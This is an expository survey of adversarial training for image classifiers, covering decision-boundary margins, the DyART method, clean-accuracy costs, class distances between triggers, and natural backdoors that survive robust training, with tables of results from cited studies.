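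Xu and colleagues applied one update of PGD training to each of two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One had received only standard training, and the other was already somewhat robust, with 42% accuracy under attack. The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the samples with a margin below 8/255 in the first network and 29.4% in the second. These samples were in the batch used for the update, so the training step reduced some of the margins it was meant to increase. A single update does not show whether the same samples' margins keep shrinking over a whole training run.

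Their remedy, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), includes the margins directly in the loss. It adds to the usual loss on clean samples a term proportional to the average of

h(R) = exp(−αR) / α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

where R is the margin of a correctly classified sample. The function falls as R grows, so training can reduce the loss by increasing margins. It is also steepest where R is small, which favours the most vulnerable samples. The cutoff r₀ excludes samples that are already far from the boundary. With the CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the slope at R = 0 is only about 1.2 times the slope at the cutoff. The cutoff may therefore matter more than the shape of the curve.

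Finding the nearest boundary point exactly requires checking the boundary with every other class. To avoid this, DyART replaces the highest score among the other classes with a smooth approximation that is never lower. The resulting "soft" boundary is slightly closer to the sample than the true one, so the soft margin is a lower bound on the true margin.

In the single-update test on the normally trained network, the boundary moved toward 29.2% of samples with margins below 4/255, and DyART reduced this share to 15.3%. Xu and colleagues then trained full models and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table includes TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy.

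| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Attack within 4/255 | Attack within 8/255 | Attack within 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART gained only 1.5 percentage points over PGD training at a bound of 8/255. If the single-update test is representative, conflicting updates therefore do not seem to be the main obstacle to higher robustness.

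The table also gives a rough picture of the margins, because a test picture's margin is larger than a given distance if the model withstands every attack on that picture within that distance. Judging by AutoAttack, about 53% of the test pictures had a margin above the usual bound of 8/255 after PGD training, but only 16% had one above 16/255.

### The shape of the boundary

The nearest boundary point is only one point on a surface that extends in thousands of dimensions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) explored more of this surface for CIFAR-10 networks in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. Starting from each of 100 test pictures, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also measured how strongly the boundary curves.

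In normally trained networks, the boundary was close in all of these directions, and its distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The results show that adversarial training increased these distances, although the abstract can be read as saying that it decreased them. The changes needed to reach the boundary became visible from about the 20th direction in the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the 50th in the normally trained one. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture did.

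Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test pictures, which makes the linear formula a better approximation. Mądry and colleagues expected robust boundaries to be more complicated, because the boundary must avoid a whole box around each sample and not just a single point. It is not obvious how this fits with the flatter boundary, but both could be true if the boundary is flat near each sample and takes more turns elsewhere, where Paiton and colleagues did not measure it.

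Adversarial training also changed which classes lay on the other side of the boundary. For every class except birds and ships, eight of the ten, the pictures had a more even mix of neighbouring classes after training. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness and similarity of meaning. The result also suggests that the benefit of adversarial training may vary considerably between pairs of classes.

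### The cost in clean accuracy

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with standard training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this drop in clean accuracy for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, by comparing each model with a normally trained network of the same or a similar design.

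| Dataset and bound | Average loss of clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the most robust model | Its accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3.5 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 17.5 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact design. When only exact matches are included, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points, and the other averages change by about half a point or less.

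Robust accuracy has improved a lot since the early models. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a RobustBench score of 43.21% for the one-step CIFAR-10 model of Wong and colleagues, compared with 75.28% for the best model in Bunzel's comparison. That model still fails on about a quarter of the test pictures under attack. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so there may be better ones by now.

Researchers disagree about why robust models are less accurate. Some think the trade-off is inherent in the data, and Bunzel credits Tsipras and colleagues with a theoretical analysis supporting this view. In the two-feature example, for instance, any classifier that reaches 92.1% clean accuracy must use essentially the same boundary as the standard one, and so must fail under attack. A larger model or more data would not help. It is less clear that photographs are like this. People easily recognise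 a picture after changes of 8/255, which suggests that pictures contain features that are both informative and robust, even if current networks do not rely on them enough.

Mądry and colleagues emphasise network capacity instead. When they trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every input, even though they learned the task well with standard training. Larger networks achieved a lower worst-case loss. This shows that a lack of capacity can reduce accuracy, but the large networks still lost accuracy too.

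The amount of training data also matters. When Xu and colleagues added artificially generated pictures to the CIFAR-10 training set, DyART's clean accuracy rose from 85.55% to 93.69%, and its accuracy under attack rose from 54.69% to 63.89%. Much of the original loss of accuracy was therefore avoidable. In Bunzel's comparison, average clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.56% for models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, though newer network designs probably contributed too.

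Pang and colleagues, whom Bunzel also cites, argue that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The usual objective requires the same label everywhere within the bound, even if the correct label changes somewhere inside it. This could matter for ambiguous pictures near the border between two classes. It is unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy on ordinary photographs, because changing each pixel by at most 8/255 rarely turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

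## Why class distances grow, and by how much

Adversarial training enlarges margins, which guarantees a minimum class distance even though the training includes no triggers. This guarantee covers only very small patterns, so it does not explain most of the growth that researchers have measured.

### The guarantee

Suppose a share r of a class is robust within radius ε, meaning that no change of size ε or less makes the model mislabel those samples. A fixed trigger of size ε or less is one such change, so it can make the model mislabel at most the remaining share, 1 − r. For example, if 60% of cat pictures are robust, no trigger within the radius can make the model label more than 40% of cat pictures as dogs.

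Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, prove the same relation for the loss:

max over δ of E[L(x + δ)] ≤ E[max over δ of L(x + δ)]

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker must choose one change δ for all samples, while on the right the attacker can choose a new δ for each sample. Since the attacker could choose the same δ every time, the right side is never smaller than the left. Adversarial training reduces the right side, which also limits the left.

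A trigger used to measure class distance has to flip 90% of the samples. If more than 10% of a class is robust within ε, the distance from that class to any other is therefore greater than ε in the same norm. This condition is easy to meet. Researchers estimate the robust fraction, r, by attacking the model, which can overestimate r because a stronger attack might succeed on more samples.

Models often do much better than the guarantee requires. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by adding the same perturbation, of up to 8/255, to every picture. Its accuracy fell only from 87.25% to 86.1%, while a normally trained network fell from 95.2% to 9.2%. The guarantee alone would have allowed a much larger drop for the PGD-trained network, since a similar network by Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8% accuracy when PGD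 could choose a new perturbation for each picture.

### Why the guarantee hardly covers patches

Patches lie far outside an L∞ bound of 8/255, however few pixels they cover. The L∞ norm of a change is never larger than its L1 norm, which measures the total change. A sample that withstands every change with an L∞ norm up to 8/255 therefore also withstands every change with an L1 norm up to that value, or about 0.03 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. But the triggers that Neural Cleanse finds in normally trained CIFAR-10 networks have average sizes of 50 to 60, more than a thousand times as large.

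Attacks in different norms also exploit different weaknesses. In the experiments in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019), most of the allowed L1 region lay inside the allowed L∞ region, yet L1 and L∞ attacks found very different adversarial examples. Some networks with proven L∞ robustness had almost no proven L2 robustness. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise concludes that L∞ adversarial training cannot guarantee protection against L2 adversarial examples.

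Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested PGD-trained models on patch-like changes. One model recognised the faces of ten people, and the attacker could draw any pattern on glasses frames covering 6.5% of the picture. The most robust version was less than 70% accurate on clean pictures, about 20 percentage points below the original model, and less than 40% accurate under strong attacks. Against stickers on stop signs, most of the adversarially trained models were at best slightly better than the original.

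The same models were much more robust to the L∞ attacks they had trained on, so Wu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the two kinds of attack rather than failed training. Their attacks only had to produce some wrong answer, which is easier than reaching a chosen class, so the results do not measure class distance. But they show that L∞ robustness does not reliably carry over to patches.

### A linear example

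In a linear classifier, robust training can increase or decrease the distance that matters for patches. Suppose every sample of a class has a score of 2 and the model changes its answer when the score reaches zero. By the formula for the linear case, the smallest L∞ change that changes the answer is 2/‖w‖₁, and the smallest L1 change is 2/‖w‖∞. A given change shifts a linear model's score by the same amount at every input, so one fixed change works on the whole class, and both numbers are class distances as well as margins.

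The table compares three models that reach this score in different ways.

| Model | Weights | Average value of each feature | L∞ distance | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | One of 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Diffuse | A hundred of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Robust | Ten of 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

An attacker who can change each feature by ε = 0.2 reduces the scores of the concentrated and diffuse models to zero, because their features average 0.2. The robust model uses features that average 0.4, so its worst-case score is 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. Adversarial training with this bound would favour the robust model over the other two.

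Switching to the robust model increases the L1 distance from 0.2 to 4 if standard training produced the concentrated model, but reduces it from 20 to 4 if standard training produced the diffuse one. The concentrated and diffuse models have the same L∞ distance, although fooling the concentrated one takes an L1 change a hundred times smaller.

For some data, no model can be robust in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for a task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Each weak feature has a small mean, η times the label, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.

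For example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sum of the weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that uses this sum is right about 97.7% of the time. An L1 attacker must change the features by a total of about 200 to bring the average sample to the boundary, but an L∞ attacker can reverse the averages of all the weak features by shifting each by 0.04. A classifier that uses only the strong feature easily withstands this L∞ attack, but an L1 change of 2 to that feature reverses the classifier's answer.

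Tramèr and Boneh show that every classifier for this task has an average error of at least 50% against the two attacks, so none can do better than always giving the same answer. L∞ training would push a model towards the strong feature, making it much easier to fool with a small patch. They point out that real data are far more complicated. The conflict was milder in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where training one model against several kinds of attack usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate model for each.

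### Giving up low-level features

Whether class distances grow therefore depends on which features the model stops using. Normally trained image classifiers seem closer to the concentrated model than to the diffuse one, because patches covering less than 1% of a picture can change their predictions. Tao, Liu and colleagues argue that adversarial training forces the model to unlearn the low-level features that such patches exploit. An attacker then needs a larger pattern that contains more of the features that distinguish the target class.

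The triggers provide some evidence for this. Those for the adversarially trained ImageNet model included the cat's face mentioned earlier and something like a beak in the turtle-to-bird trigger, whereas those for the normally trained model showed nothing recognisable. These are only a few examples, and judging what a pattern resembles is subjective.

Mummadi and colleagues found similar changes in universal perturbations. The smallest perturbation that fooled a normally trained CIFAR-10 network looked like fine noise. After training with perturbations shared by several images, the smallest successful one was more structured, and when training allowed large perturbations, it looked almost like an object.

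They suggest that this is because universal perturbations can only add patterns to a picture. A change computed for one picture can also weaken the edges of the object already there. A universal perturbation has to work on pictures the attacker has not seen, so it cannot target their edges and has to add stronger patterns of the target class. A trigger also has to add stronger patterns, since a small patch in a fixed position hides little of most pictures. This would also explain why the universal attack did so little damage to the PGD-trained network.

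Other results fit this explanation less well. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the universal perturbations for ordinary adversarially trained models still looked like fine noise, although they had to be larger. In the adversarially trained ImageNet model of Tao, Liu and colleagues, changing a prediction from turtle to bird still took a smaller trigger than changing one from dog to cat. A model that no longer used any meaningless features would probably reverse that order.

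The benefit of adversarial training extends well beyond the training bound, which is stronger evidence that the model changes its features. Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest L∞ change that, when added to every image, makes a CIFAR-10 ResNet20 misclassify 75% of them. On the scale from 0 to 255, it was 14.9 for the normally trained network. After adversarial training with changes of at most 2, it rose to 32.87, while clean accuracy fell from 93.25% to 91.45%. The guarantee covers only changes of up to 2, so it cannot explain an increase of about 18. Smaller weights on fragile features could explain it, because they weaken the effect of changes of any size.

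### Measured class distances

Tao, Liu and colleagues compared class distances in normally and adversarially trained models, using the Neural Cleanse protocol described earlier. The table lists the average distance over all ordered pairs of classes. The LISA dataset contains American traffic signs, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

| Dataset and network | Distance, normal training | Distance, adversarial training | Ratio | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
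|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 53.49 | 209.59 | 3.9 | 91.52% | 74.87% |
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 60.67 | 189.49 | 3.1 | 88.09% | 73.94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 61.14 | 201.07 | 3.3 | 92.30% | 76.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 57.80 | 195.90 | 3.4 | 92.71% | 78.45% |
| SVHN, NiN | 64.63 | 90.10 | 1.4 | 95.61% | 91.63% |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 55.11 | 78.27 | 1.4 | 95.15% | 92.94% |
| LISA, small CNN | 68.47 | 213.70 | 3.1 | 97.30% | 75.43% |
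| LISA, ResNet20 | 72.05 | 215.07 | 3.0 | 98.86% | 80.54% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 56.93 | 88.51 | 1.6 | 95.28% | 90.96% |

The average class distance grew in all nine cases. If the trigger sizes include each colour channel separately, as they do for ImageNet, the average trigger for the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 grew from about 4 by 4 pixels to about 8 by 8, in a 32 by 32 image.

For ImageNet, Tao, Liu and colleagues only give examples. The dog-to-cat distance rose from 1,058 to 1,598, an increase of 51%, and the patch grew to about 23 by 23 pixels. They downloaded the two models from different sources, so the training method may not be the only difference between them.

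Class distances roughly tripled or more on CIFAR-10 and LISA, but grew by about 40% to 55% on SVHN and GTSRB. The training bound cannot explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because it was nearly the same for both: 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10 and 0.03 for SVHN. It may partly explain the difference between the two traffic sign datasets, since it was 0.1 for LISA and 0.03 for GTSRB, but LISA also had far fewer training images (5,635 compared with 35,289).

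Robustness to adversarial examples does not predict the growth either. The GTSRB network kept 68.7% accuracy under attacks within its training bound, the highest of the nine networks, but its class distance grew by little more than half. The CIFAR-10 networks kept only 41% to 43%, and their distances more than tripled.

### Does lost accuracy explain the growth?

The six models whose distances grew about threefold or more also lost more clean accuracy, between 14 and 22 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the other three. A model can have large class distances simply because it is bad at its task. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives every picture the same label has no triggers for any other class, so its distances to those classes are infinite.

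Tao, Liu and colleagues cite low accuracy when they explain why adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models have larger class distances than normally trained models hardened with MOTH. But another of their results suggests that lower accuracy alone isn't enough to explain the larger distances. When they retrained the small LISA network on a trigger found by Neural Cleanse, its accuracy fell from 97.30% to 82.67%, but its average class distance rose only from 68.47 to 74.94. Adversarial training reduced the same network's accuracy to 75.43% and tripled its distance. This comparison covers only one network, and retraining on the trigger reduced accuracy somewhat less than adversarial training did, but the difference in distance is large.

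Lost accuracy could also be a side effect of the process that increases the distances, as in the earlier two-feature example. CIFAR-10 networks may rely on many fragile but informative features, and so lose more accuracy and gain more distance. House numbers may offer fewer such features, since digit shapes are already reliable. Tao, Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Comparing normally and adversarially trained models of equal accuracy would help separate these explanations. That should be easier now than in 2022, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, higher than that of any normally trained CIFAR-10 model in the table.

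Part of the growth could also come from a less effective trigger search, possibly because of masked gradients. Tramèr and Boneh found that MNIST models trained against L∞ attacks had masked gradients, which hinder gradient-based attacks in other norms. One model appeared to withstand gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but its accuracy dropped to 52% when they included gradient-free attacks. Neural Cleanse also follows gradients, so it could have the same problem on a model trained against L∞ attacks. The effect may be smaller on colour photographs, because MNIST images are unusual in being nearly black and white, which makes L∞ attacks easy to block.

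### Universal adversarial training

Triggers are fixed patterns, so training on fixed patterns might help against them. Early attempts computed a few universal perturbations in advance and added them to the training pictures. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) describes the gains as marginal, because these perturbations never change, while ordinary adversarial training constantly updates its perturbations. But computing a new universal perturbation for every batch would take far too long.

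Shafahi and colleagues solved this by keeping a single perturbation δ and improving it throughout training. For each batch of pictures, their method, universal adversarial training, does the following:

1. Add the current δ to every picture and update the weights to reduce the loss.
2. Compute how the average loss of the batch depends on δ, and move each value of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
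3. Clip δ to the L∞ bound and keep it for the next batch.

This takes about twice as long as standard training, while PGD training with seven steps takes about four times as long again. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One step per sample (FGSM) | 91.42% | 51.0% |
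| Seven PGD steps per sample | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.50% | 91.8% |

Universal training protected best against universal perturbations and reduced clean accuracy by less than 2 points. It protected much less against perturbations computed for each picture, with accuracy of only 17.21% under a 20-step PGD attack.

Mummadi and colleagues use an intermediate method, shared adversarial training, which divides each batch into groups of, for example, 64 pictures and computes one PGD change per group. It takes no longer than ordinary PGD training. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 described earlier, it raised the smallest successful universal change from 14.9 to 44.08, with a clean accuracy of 89.94%. Ordinary adversarial training reached values about 5 lower at the same accuracy.

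Universal training increased class distances much less. Tao, Liu and colleagues used the method of Shafahi and colleagues and found an average increase of 20.80% across five CIFAR-10 and SVHN models. Including the four other models in the table of class distances raises the average to about 24%. On ImageNet, the dog-to-cat distance rose only from 1,058 to 1,118.

They give two reasons. First, universal perturbations are untargeted. Training on a perturbation that makes the model classify some dogs as cats and others as horses or frogs does not specifically protect against the smallest pattern that makes it classify dogs as cats. Second, the L∞ bound rules out the large changes that patches make. Targeted universal perturbations are hard to find within a small bound, and training with a larger bound greatly reduces clean accuracy.

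Mummadi and colleagues add some detail to the first reason. On the ImageNet subset, they found that untargeted universal perturbations made a normally trained model predict the same wrong class almost every time. At the start of universal training, the perturbation may therefore act much like a trigger for one class and do little to push inputs toward the others. Adversarially trained models spread their wrong predictions over many more classes, so a single perturbation no longer tested any one pair of classes very hard.

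These reasons apply to every network, but the results varied widely. The average distance rose from 53.49 to 96.00 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet20 but fell from 60.67 to 57.56 for the NiN trained on the same pictures. It rose by more than 70% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50 and fell for the SVHN ResNet32. Something about the combination of network and data must also matter, but Tao, Liu and colleagues do not say what.

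The comparison with ordinary adversarial training is also uneven. Tao, Liu and colleagues chose the bounds for universal training to preserve clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they used 4/255, half their bound for PGD. Over the same five models, universal training lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and increased the average distance by about 11, while ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.7 points and increased the distance by about 95. The increase per point of accuracy lost was therefore similar, at about 7 for universal and 9 for ordinary adversarial training. A smaller bound cannot fully explain universal training's smaller increase in distance, because on SVHN its bound was larger (0.05 compared with 0.03) and the increase was still smaller.

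### Does the boundary bend or turn?

Tao, Liu and colleagues explain the limits of adversarial training with a drawing of two classes as clouds of dots. Standard training separates the clouds with a straight line. Adversarial training puts a small ball around each dot, and the boundary bends to avoid the balls. Moving most of one cloud across the boundary then takes a longer shift, but the boundary still follows the individual dots closest to it. In the drawing, the class distances would be largest if the boundary were perpendicular to the line between the centres of the two clouds.

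The drawing is only an illustration, but a linear classifier makes part of it precise. Let μ_a and μ_b be the average samples of the two classes. The distance from μ_a to the boundary plus the distance from μ_b to the boundary is

w·(μ_a − μ_b) / ‖w‖_q ≤ ‖μ_a − μ_b‖_p

The constant b, which shifts the boundary without turning it, does not appear in this sum. Shifting the boundary away from one class therefore brings it closer to the other by the same amount, and only turning it can increase the sum. The averages in the table of class distances include both directions for every pair, and they all grew. If deep networks behave even roughly like linear ones, their boundaries must have turned towards different features.

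The best direction for w depends on the norm. With the L2 norm, the sum is largest when w points from one average to the other, which makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between them, as in the drawing. With the L1 norm, which Tao, Liu and colleagues use to measure triggers, the sum is largest when all the weights have equal magnitude and their signs match the differences between the averages. With the L∞ norm, it is largest when all the weight is on the feature whose averages differ most. L∞ training and L1 class distances can therefore favour quite different boundaries.

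Two other findings count against the explanation that the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary was flatter after adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues found that training with a bound of 2 increased the universal distance by 18, whereas a boundary that bent only enough to clear the balls would move by roughly 2.

Class distances can still grow after adversarial training, as the drawing shows. When Tao, Liu and colleagues trained the adversarially trained models further, directly on triggers, the distances grew by about another 50% on average, with less than one point of further accuracy loss. The inequality also shows why this growth is limited for similar classes. In a linear model, the two distances cannot add up to more than the distance between the classes' average samples, which may be small for classes as alike as cats and dogs.

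## Natural backdoors that survive adversarial training

The class distances measured so far apply mainly to patches. An attacker can also tint a picture, lay a faint pattern over it or warp it slightly. A model that has become resistant to one of these attacks may still be vulnerable to another.

### Four classes of trigger

Tao, Wang and colleagues started from eleven published attacks that inject backdoors into image classifiers, and searched normally trained models for natural triggers of the same form. They sorted the attacks into four classes by how each one limits the size of the change. A trigger g stays within the limit β if

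Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

where h turns a picture into the quantities that must stay similar, and Φ is the distance between them. For a patch, h leaves the picture as it is and Φ counts the pixels that differ (the L0 norm). For a colour filter, h extracts features of the picture, such as the mean and standard deviation of its pixel values, and Φ is the Euclidean distance between the features before and after the change.

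The limit approximates the requirement that a person can still recognise the picture's subject, which a program cannot check directly. It allows much larger changes than adversarial training usually covers.

The table shows the average success rates of universal and label-specific triggers for 20 normally trained CIFAR-10 models.

| Class | Trigger | Universal | Label-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
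| I: few pixels change | Fixed patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| I | Patch whose place and pattern vary with the picture | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| I | Pattern whose shape also varies with the picture | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| I | Half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| II: small L2 change | Slight warping | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| II | Faint noise from a generator network | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| III: small L∞ change | Blended pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
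| III | Reflection, as if in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| III | Faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| IV: small change in features | Colour filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| IV | Change of style, such as sunrise light | 89.78% | 96.64% |

The universal figures are the best results among five or six target classes per model, so a target class chosen in advance would usually be harder to reach. Only warping had little success. Tao, Wang and colleagues think this is because it twists lines in a very specific way that does not occur in the real world.

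The same researchers also tried a trigger outside the four classes, one that no published attack had used. It was a fixed change to a picture's frequency components, mostly the high frequencies, and it looked like raindrops or ripples on the picture. The trigger succeeded on 89.40% of inputs on average across 20 models.

### How far outside the training bound are these triggers?

A rough calculation shows how the triggers compare with the bounds used in adversarial training. It assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

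| Change | L∞ norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of 22 × 22 pixels, each value moved by half its range | 128/255 | 19 |
| Stripes with an amplitude of 20/255 | 20/255 | 22 |
| Darkening of the whole picture by 30/255 | 30/255 | 46 |
| Typical large training bound | 8/255 | 5 |

Patches change pixel values by far more than the usual L∞ bounds allow, but an L2 bound of 5 covers some of them, up to about 6 by 6 pixels if each value changes by half its range.

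Faint patterns over the whole picture are the triggers most similar to the perturbations used in adversarial training, because both change every value a little. If a pattern's amplitude is below ε, it falls within the L∞ bound. But the study allowed natural triggers as strong as the injected ones. Stripes can have an amplitude of 20/255, and a blended pattern can make up 20% of the picture, enough to shift a value by 51/255. There is still reason to expect some protection, because in experiments by Mummadi and colleagues the benefit of adversarial training extended well beyond the training bound.

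Colour filters change most of the picture by more than the usual L^p bounds allow, even if the result looks like an ordinary photograph. Triggers that change features can do the same. An encoder network converts the picture into features, the trigger alters these in a fixed way, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. Because the encoder is separate, the attacker does not have to tamper with the classifier. The same change in features can alter the pixels of two pictures by very different amounts, so no L^p bound on pixels corresponds to a given limit on features.

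Adversarial training does little to stop a model from using the features that a filter changes. Suppose the pictures of one class have an average brightness of 0.6, those of another class 0.4, and the model separates them at 0.5. An L∞ attacker with ε = 4/255 can shift the brightness by less than 0.02. Brightness is therefore a robust feature, and the model may even rely on it more as training reduces its use of fragile textures. But a filter that darkens a picture by 30/255 lowers its brightness by 0.12, which moves the average picture of the brighter class across the boundary.

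### The test on robust ImageNet models

Tao, Wang and colleagues also tested five downloaded ResNet50 ImageNet models that had been adversarially trained with different L2 radii. They searched each model for patch and feature-space triggers, and counted a trigger as valid only if it was no larger than the trigger of a comparable injected attack.

For feature-space triggers, the search adjusted a single convolutional layer between the encoder and the decoder. Its objective combined the usual loss for the target class with a penalty proportional to (Φ/β)^b, with b > 1. The penalty is small for changes well within the limit and rises steeply as they approach it.

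For the models adversarially trained with small radii, the search consistently found valid patches with success rates above 70%. For the model trained with a radius of 5.0, the search found a patch much larger than the limit. That model was 56.13% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 75.80% for the normally trained model.

The results for feature-space triggers were less regular. At a radius of 1.0, the success rate fell to 20.00%, with a clean accuracy of 70.43%. But at a radius of 3.0, the search found a valid trigger that succeeded on 60.00% of the samples. Tao, Wang and colleagues conclude that a model that is robust to stronger adversarial attacks is not necessarily more robust to natural backdoors.

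The 60% is the more informative of these two figures because a trigger that works at 3.0 is a real weakness. The low success rate at 1.0 may partly reflect a poor search, which would make the model look safer than it is. Chance could also explain part of the increase if the researchers tried as few target classes here as in their main experiments. Another possible explanation is greater reliance on colour and brightness, as in the example above, but they did not test it.

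They also did not search the robust models for blended patterns, reflections or stripes. These are the triggers most similar to the changes used in adversarial training, so the test may give too pessimistic a picture of natural backdoors as a whole.

### Training on one kind of change and testing on another

Other research on adversarial examples suggests that adversarial training often protects against some attacks better than others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then tested models trained on L∞ or L2 changes against six other attacks: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the JPEG encoding, and simulated fog, snow and striped noise. The attacker optimised each change for the individual picture.

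The score for an attack is the sum of a model's accuracies at six attack strengths, divided by the corresponding sum for the best models trained against that attack, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the model does as well as those models. The radii in the table are for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Score against L2 | Mean score against the six unseen attacks |
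|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Adversarial training improved the mean score against attacks it had not covered from 14.0 to as much as 50.7. But even the best model was only about half as robust to these attacks as models trained for each one.

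Raising the L∞ training bound from 4/255 to 32/255 made the model more robust to L∞ attacks but less robust to unseen attacks, and its score against L2 attacks fell sharply. Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain these drops, because the L2 model with the largest radius had even lower clean accuracy and still had a mean score of 50.5. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted too closely to L∞ changes.

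However, this does not explain the feature-space result at a radius of 3.0. Tao, Wang and colleagues used L2 training with radii of up to 5, and the mean score of Kang and colleagues' L2 models was still rising in this range. Fog optimised for one picture is also easier to make than a filter that works on a whole class, so a low score against fog does not prove that a natural backdoor exists.

Robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. One of Kang and colleagues' L2-trained models seemed to resist weak elastic warping but failed against strong warping. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that, even within a single kind of attack, CIFAR-10 models trained for one perturbation level became substantially less robust when tested at another. The paper instead proposes a single network that takes the expected level as an additional input,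 and it performed well even when that level was wrong.

Malware detectors are an even clearer example of failed transfer. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares PGD, which makes small changes throughout the input, with MalGuise, which makes sparse changes that preserve the program's structure. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Raising the PGD bound from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably help either. Programs are very different from photographs, but a small patch on a photograph differs from an L∞ change in much the same way, because the patch is sparse and the L∞ change is dense.

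### The same pattern with triggers

Training directly on triggers also protects against some kinds of trigger better than others. Tao, Wang and colleagues trained one model further on patches and, in a separate experiment, on feature-space triggers. They then searched each version again for several kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Original model | Trained on patches | Trained on feature-space triggers |
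|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Patch that varies with the picture | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Half of another picture | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Colour filter | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Change of style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Each kind of training worked best against triggers of its own class and helped somewhat against the others. The patches in this experiment were large, visible changes, so small training bounds cannot be the only reason that robustness fails to transfer. Training also has to include changes that exploit the same features as the triggers. DECK, a defence from largely the same group, therefore trains on whole-image triggers.

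Neither kind of training helped when the trigger was half of another picture, which contains real features of the second class that a model should not learn to ignore.

### Evidence of wider transfer

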